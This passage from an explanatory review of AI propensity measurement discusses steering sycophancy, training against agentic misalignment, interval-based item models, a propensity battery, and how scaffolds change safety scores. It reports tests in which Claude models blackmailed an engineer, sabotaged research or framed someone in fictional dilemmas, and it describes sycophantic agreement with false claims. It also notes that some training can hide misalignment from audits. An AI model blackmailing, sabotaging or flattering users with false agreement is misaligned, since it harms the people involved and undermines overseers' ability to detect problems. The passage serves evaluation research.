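The evidence that sycophantic and genuine *agreement* are separate is weaker. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single tendency to agree with the user controlled both kinds of agreement, strengthening it could only increase agreement with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already at its maximum. Weakening it could only reduce agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero. The experiments increased sycophantic agreement and reduced genuine agreement, so a single tendency could have produced the same results.

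A harder test partly answers this objection. On questions that invite misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so steering could raise or lower the rate. Steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour, and the corresponding ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The model's directions for the two behaviours are also almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07).

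No one has run a comparable test of praise on natural conversations. Vennemeyer and colleagues made their examples by adding compliments such as "That was such an insightful question" to answers, and they acknowledge that no existing benchmark of realistic conversations measures praise directly. Subtler flattery might be harder to separate from agreement.

### What steering can and cannot settle

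Steering can separate behaviours that rise and fall together in every released model, by changing one and leaving the other alone. If human raters reward both agreement and compliments, for example, the two scores may correlate only because developers trained the behaviours together.

Earlier studies steered "sycophancy" with a single direction, but this does not establish that it has a single mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the directions of all the behaviours in the mixture, so steering with it can change several separate behaviours at once.

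Whether agreement and praise should count as two constructs depends on what the scores are for. If they correlated at 0.95 across released models, a buyer choosing between those models would learn little from the second score. A developer trying to stop a model from endorsing false medical claims needs both, because training that removes compliments might not reduce the false agreement. The correlation could also weaken once developers target one of the behaviours.

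Separate mechanisms are too common for each to justify a new construct. Researchers could probably find distinct directions for compliments in French and compliments in English, and steer one without much effect on the other, but few people would want two benchmarks for that reason. A separate name is more useful when the behaviours have different consequences, respond to different remedies, or vary independently in the models people use.

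### Which training carries over

Training experiments provide a similar test, with changes that are closer to what developers do in practice.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. The test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time. The table shows the results after further training on different data.

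| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising *users* who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods scored equally well on the test, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on the audits, even though its training data never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in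 situations far from its training data.

The same score can therefore mean different things in different models. A low rate of blackmail might have indicated broadly good behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, but in a model trained on similar dilemmas it may show little more than successful training on that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

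Training on two other kinds of data also carried over: documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave, and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents did not resemble the test scenarios, and their benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

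These experiments cannot determine how many dispositions there are. Two kinds of training lowered the same test score, but only one improved the audit results. When an improvement does not carry over, the cause may therefore be the training data rather than a real separation between the behaviours. Improvement across behaviours is also ambiguous, because the advice data drew on many sections of the constitution and could have improved several distinct dispositions at once. The experiments also come from one company and mainly used its small and mid-sized models.

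The links between behaviours may also differ from model to model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training after training each on documents about a different set of principles, and the models adopted different values. Behaviour can also change with context within one model. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An apparent single disposition of the model may partly belong to the character it is playing.

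### When the best level is in the middle

The analyses so far assume that a model with more of a property does steadily better, or steadily worse, on any test of it. This is reasonable for capabilities, since more mathematical skill should not make a model fail a math problem. It may not hold for a propensity such as caution, because a model can fail by being either too cautious or too bold.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payoff, $15. A model that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

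Their statistical model gives each item an interval of suitable levels, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. A model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)) / σ(sr)²,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), r is half the width of the interval and s determines how steeply success falls off at the edges. The first term is small when θ is too low and the second when it is too high. Dividing by σ(sr)² makes the probability exactly 1 at the midpoint. The slope s is itself a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the edges sharper for narrow intervals.

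In the gambling example, the suitable interval for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, and its probability of success falls to 54% at the upper limit of 1, 17% at 2 and 4% at 3. If an item has no upper limit, the second term and the divisor both become 1, so the usual model of capability, the two-parameter item response curve, is a special case of this one.

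The width of the interval depends on the stakes. Suppose a model has an irrational preference for red and must choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. A slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly if the blue pot contains $101, but it takes a strong preference if the blue pot contains $200.

An ordinary correlation can miss such a relationship completely. Suppose five models have caution levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and succeed on 20%, 60%, 90%, 60% and 20% of tasks. Caution fully determines success, yet the correlation is zero. Among the three least cautious models it is almost 1, and among the three most cautious it is almost −1. An analyst could therefore get any of these three results, depending on which models they included.

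Factor analysis uses only correlations, so it has the same problem. It could assign the success rate and a direct measure of caution to two unrelated factors, although both depend on one propensity. This could also happen with refusals. If a test required a model to refuse a harmful request *and* answer a similar harmless one, moderately strict models would score best, so scores might not correlate with strictness.

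To check their estimates, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to instruct 12 models to show each of four propensities at seven levels. The propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The estimated level correlated with the instructed level at 0.90 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion had the weakest results, with only four of the 12 models reaching 0.90. The results show that the scale responds to instructions, but they provide less evidence about how stable a model's uninstructed behaviour is.

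They also predicted which of 360 reading questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the text. For models with a neutral prompt, adding annotations for ultracrepidarianism to those for 18 capabilities raised the average accuracy from 0.673 to 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. This gain is as small as the gain on the six ordinary benchmarks. It suggests the annotations contain useful information, but a simpler model of propensity might have captured it too.

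### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the interval approach to 28 propensities. A language model wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items, each intended for a particular interval on a scale from −3 to +3. Another language model then estimated each item's interval without access to the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both estimated limits were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy.

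Unlike the gambling example, no single item requires a middle level. Half the items fail only models that are too low on the scale, and the other half fail only models that are too high. Combining both kinds can still locate a model between the extremes. The team has not yet used the battery to estimate any AI system's propensities, and agreement between two language models cannot show that the items measure what their names suggest.

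The battery also includes pairs of propensities with similar names. "Need for power" is the tendency to seek personal impact or control, while "power" as a value is the tendency to regard status and control as desirable. Achievement has a similar pair. Romero and colleagues keep the pairs separate because psychologists do not treat them as interchangeable in people, but they say that nobody has shown whether the distinction holds for AI. They also ask anyone who proposes another propensity to prove that it adds something to the existing 28. This is in effect a spanning test, and these two pairs would be good places to start applying it.

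### The same questions under different conditions

The same model can also score differently on the same questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into several steps. One scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools, and another adds a critic that reviews the first answer. The third, "map-reduce", splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately, and combines the results. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data and analysed 60,112 answers.

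Averaged over models and benchmarks, the tool-using and critic scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. These averages don't reliably predict results for individual models, as the sycophancy benchmark shows. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic. The first two columns of results come from 500 multiple-choice questions, and the last two from a separate experiment with 70 questions in two formats.

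| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Under map-reduce, Opus fell 16.8 points, from first place to third, while Llama rose 18.8. With 500 questions per model, shifts this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They almost cancelled out, so the average over the five models rose only 0.4 points.

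Some of the effect of map-reduce comes from changing the question. The steps that answered the separate parts seldom saw the multiple-choice options. On 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions, Gringras added the options back to every step. This recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety for four models, but none for Llama. A developer who deploys a model in such a scaffold will see the lower scores either way, but those scores are not good evidence that the model has become less safe in general.

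Changing the format had an even larger effect on sycophancy. Across the five models, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% with multiple choice to 53.3% with open-ended answers. The rise was about five points on the bias questions and six on TruthfulQA. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. A generally lenient judge is unlikely to explain all of it, because scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by 9.2 points with open-ended answers.

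Gringras also reports that the format changes which model looks least sycophantic, with GPT-5.2 ahead on multiple choice and Opus ahead on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weaker, because Opus was 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the larger set of 500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2's lead in the smaller experiment may be due to the choice of 70 questions.

Gringras estimated that a composite score over the four benchmarks has a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. There are too few models and benchmarks to tell whether the composite would rank models well or be nearly useless. Gringras therefore advises against basing a release decision on a single safety score and recommends testing each model in the configuration people will use.
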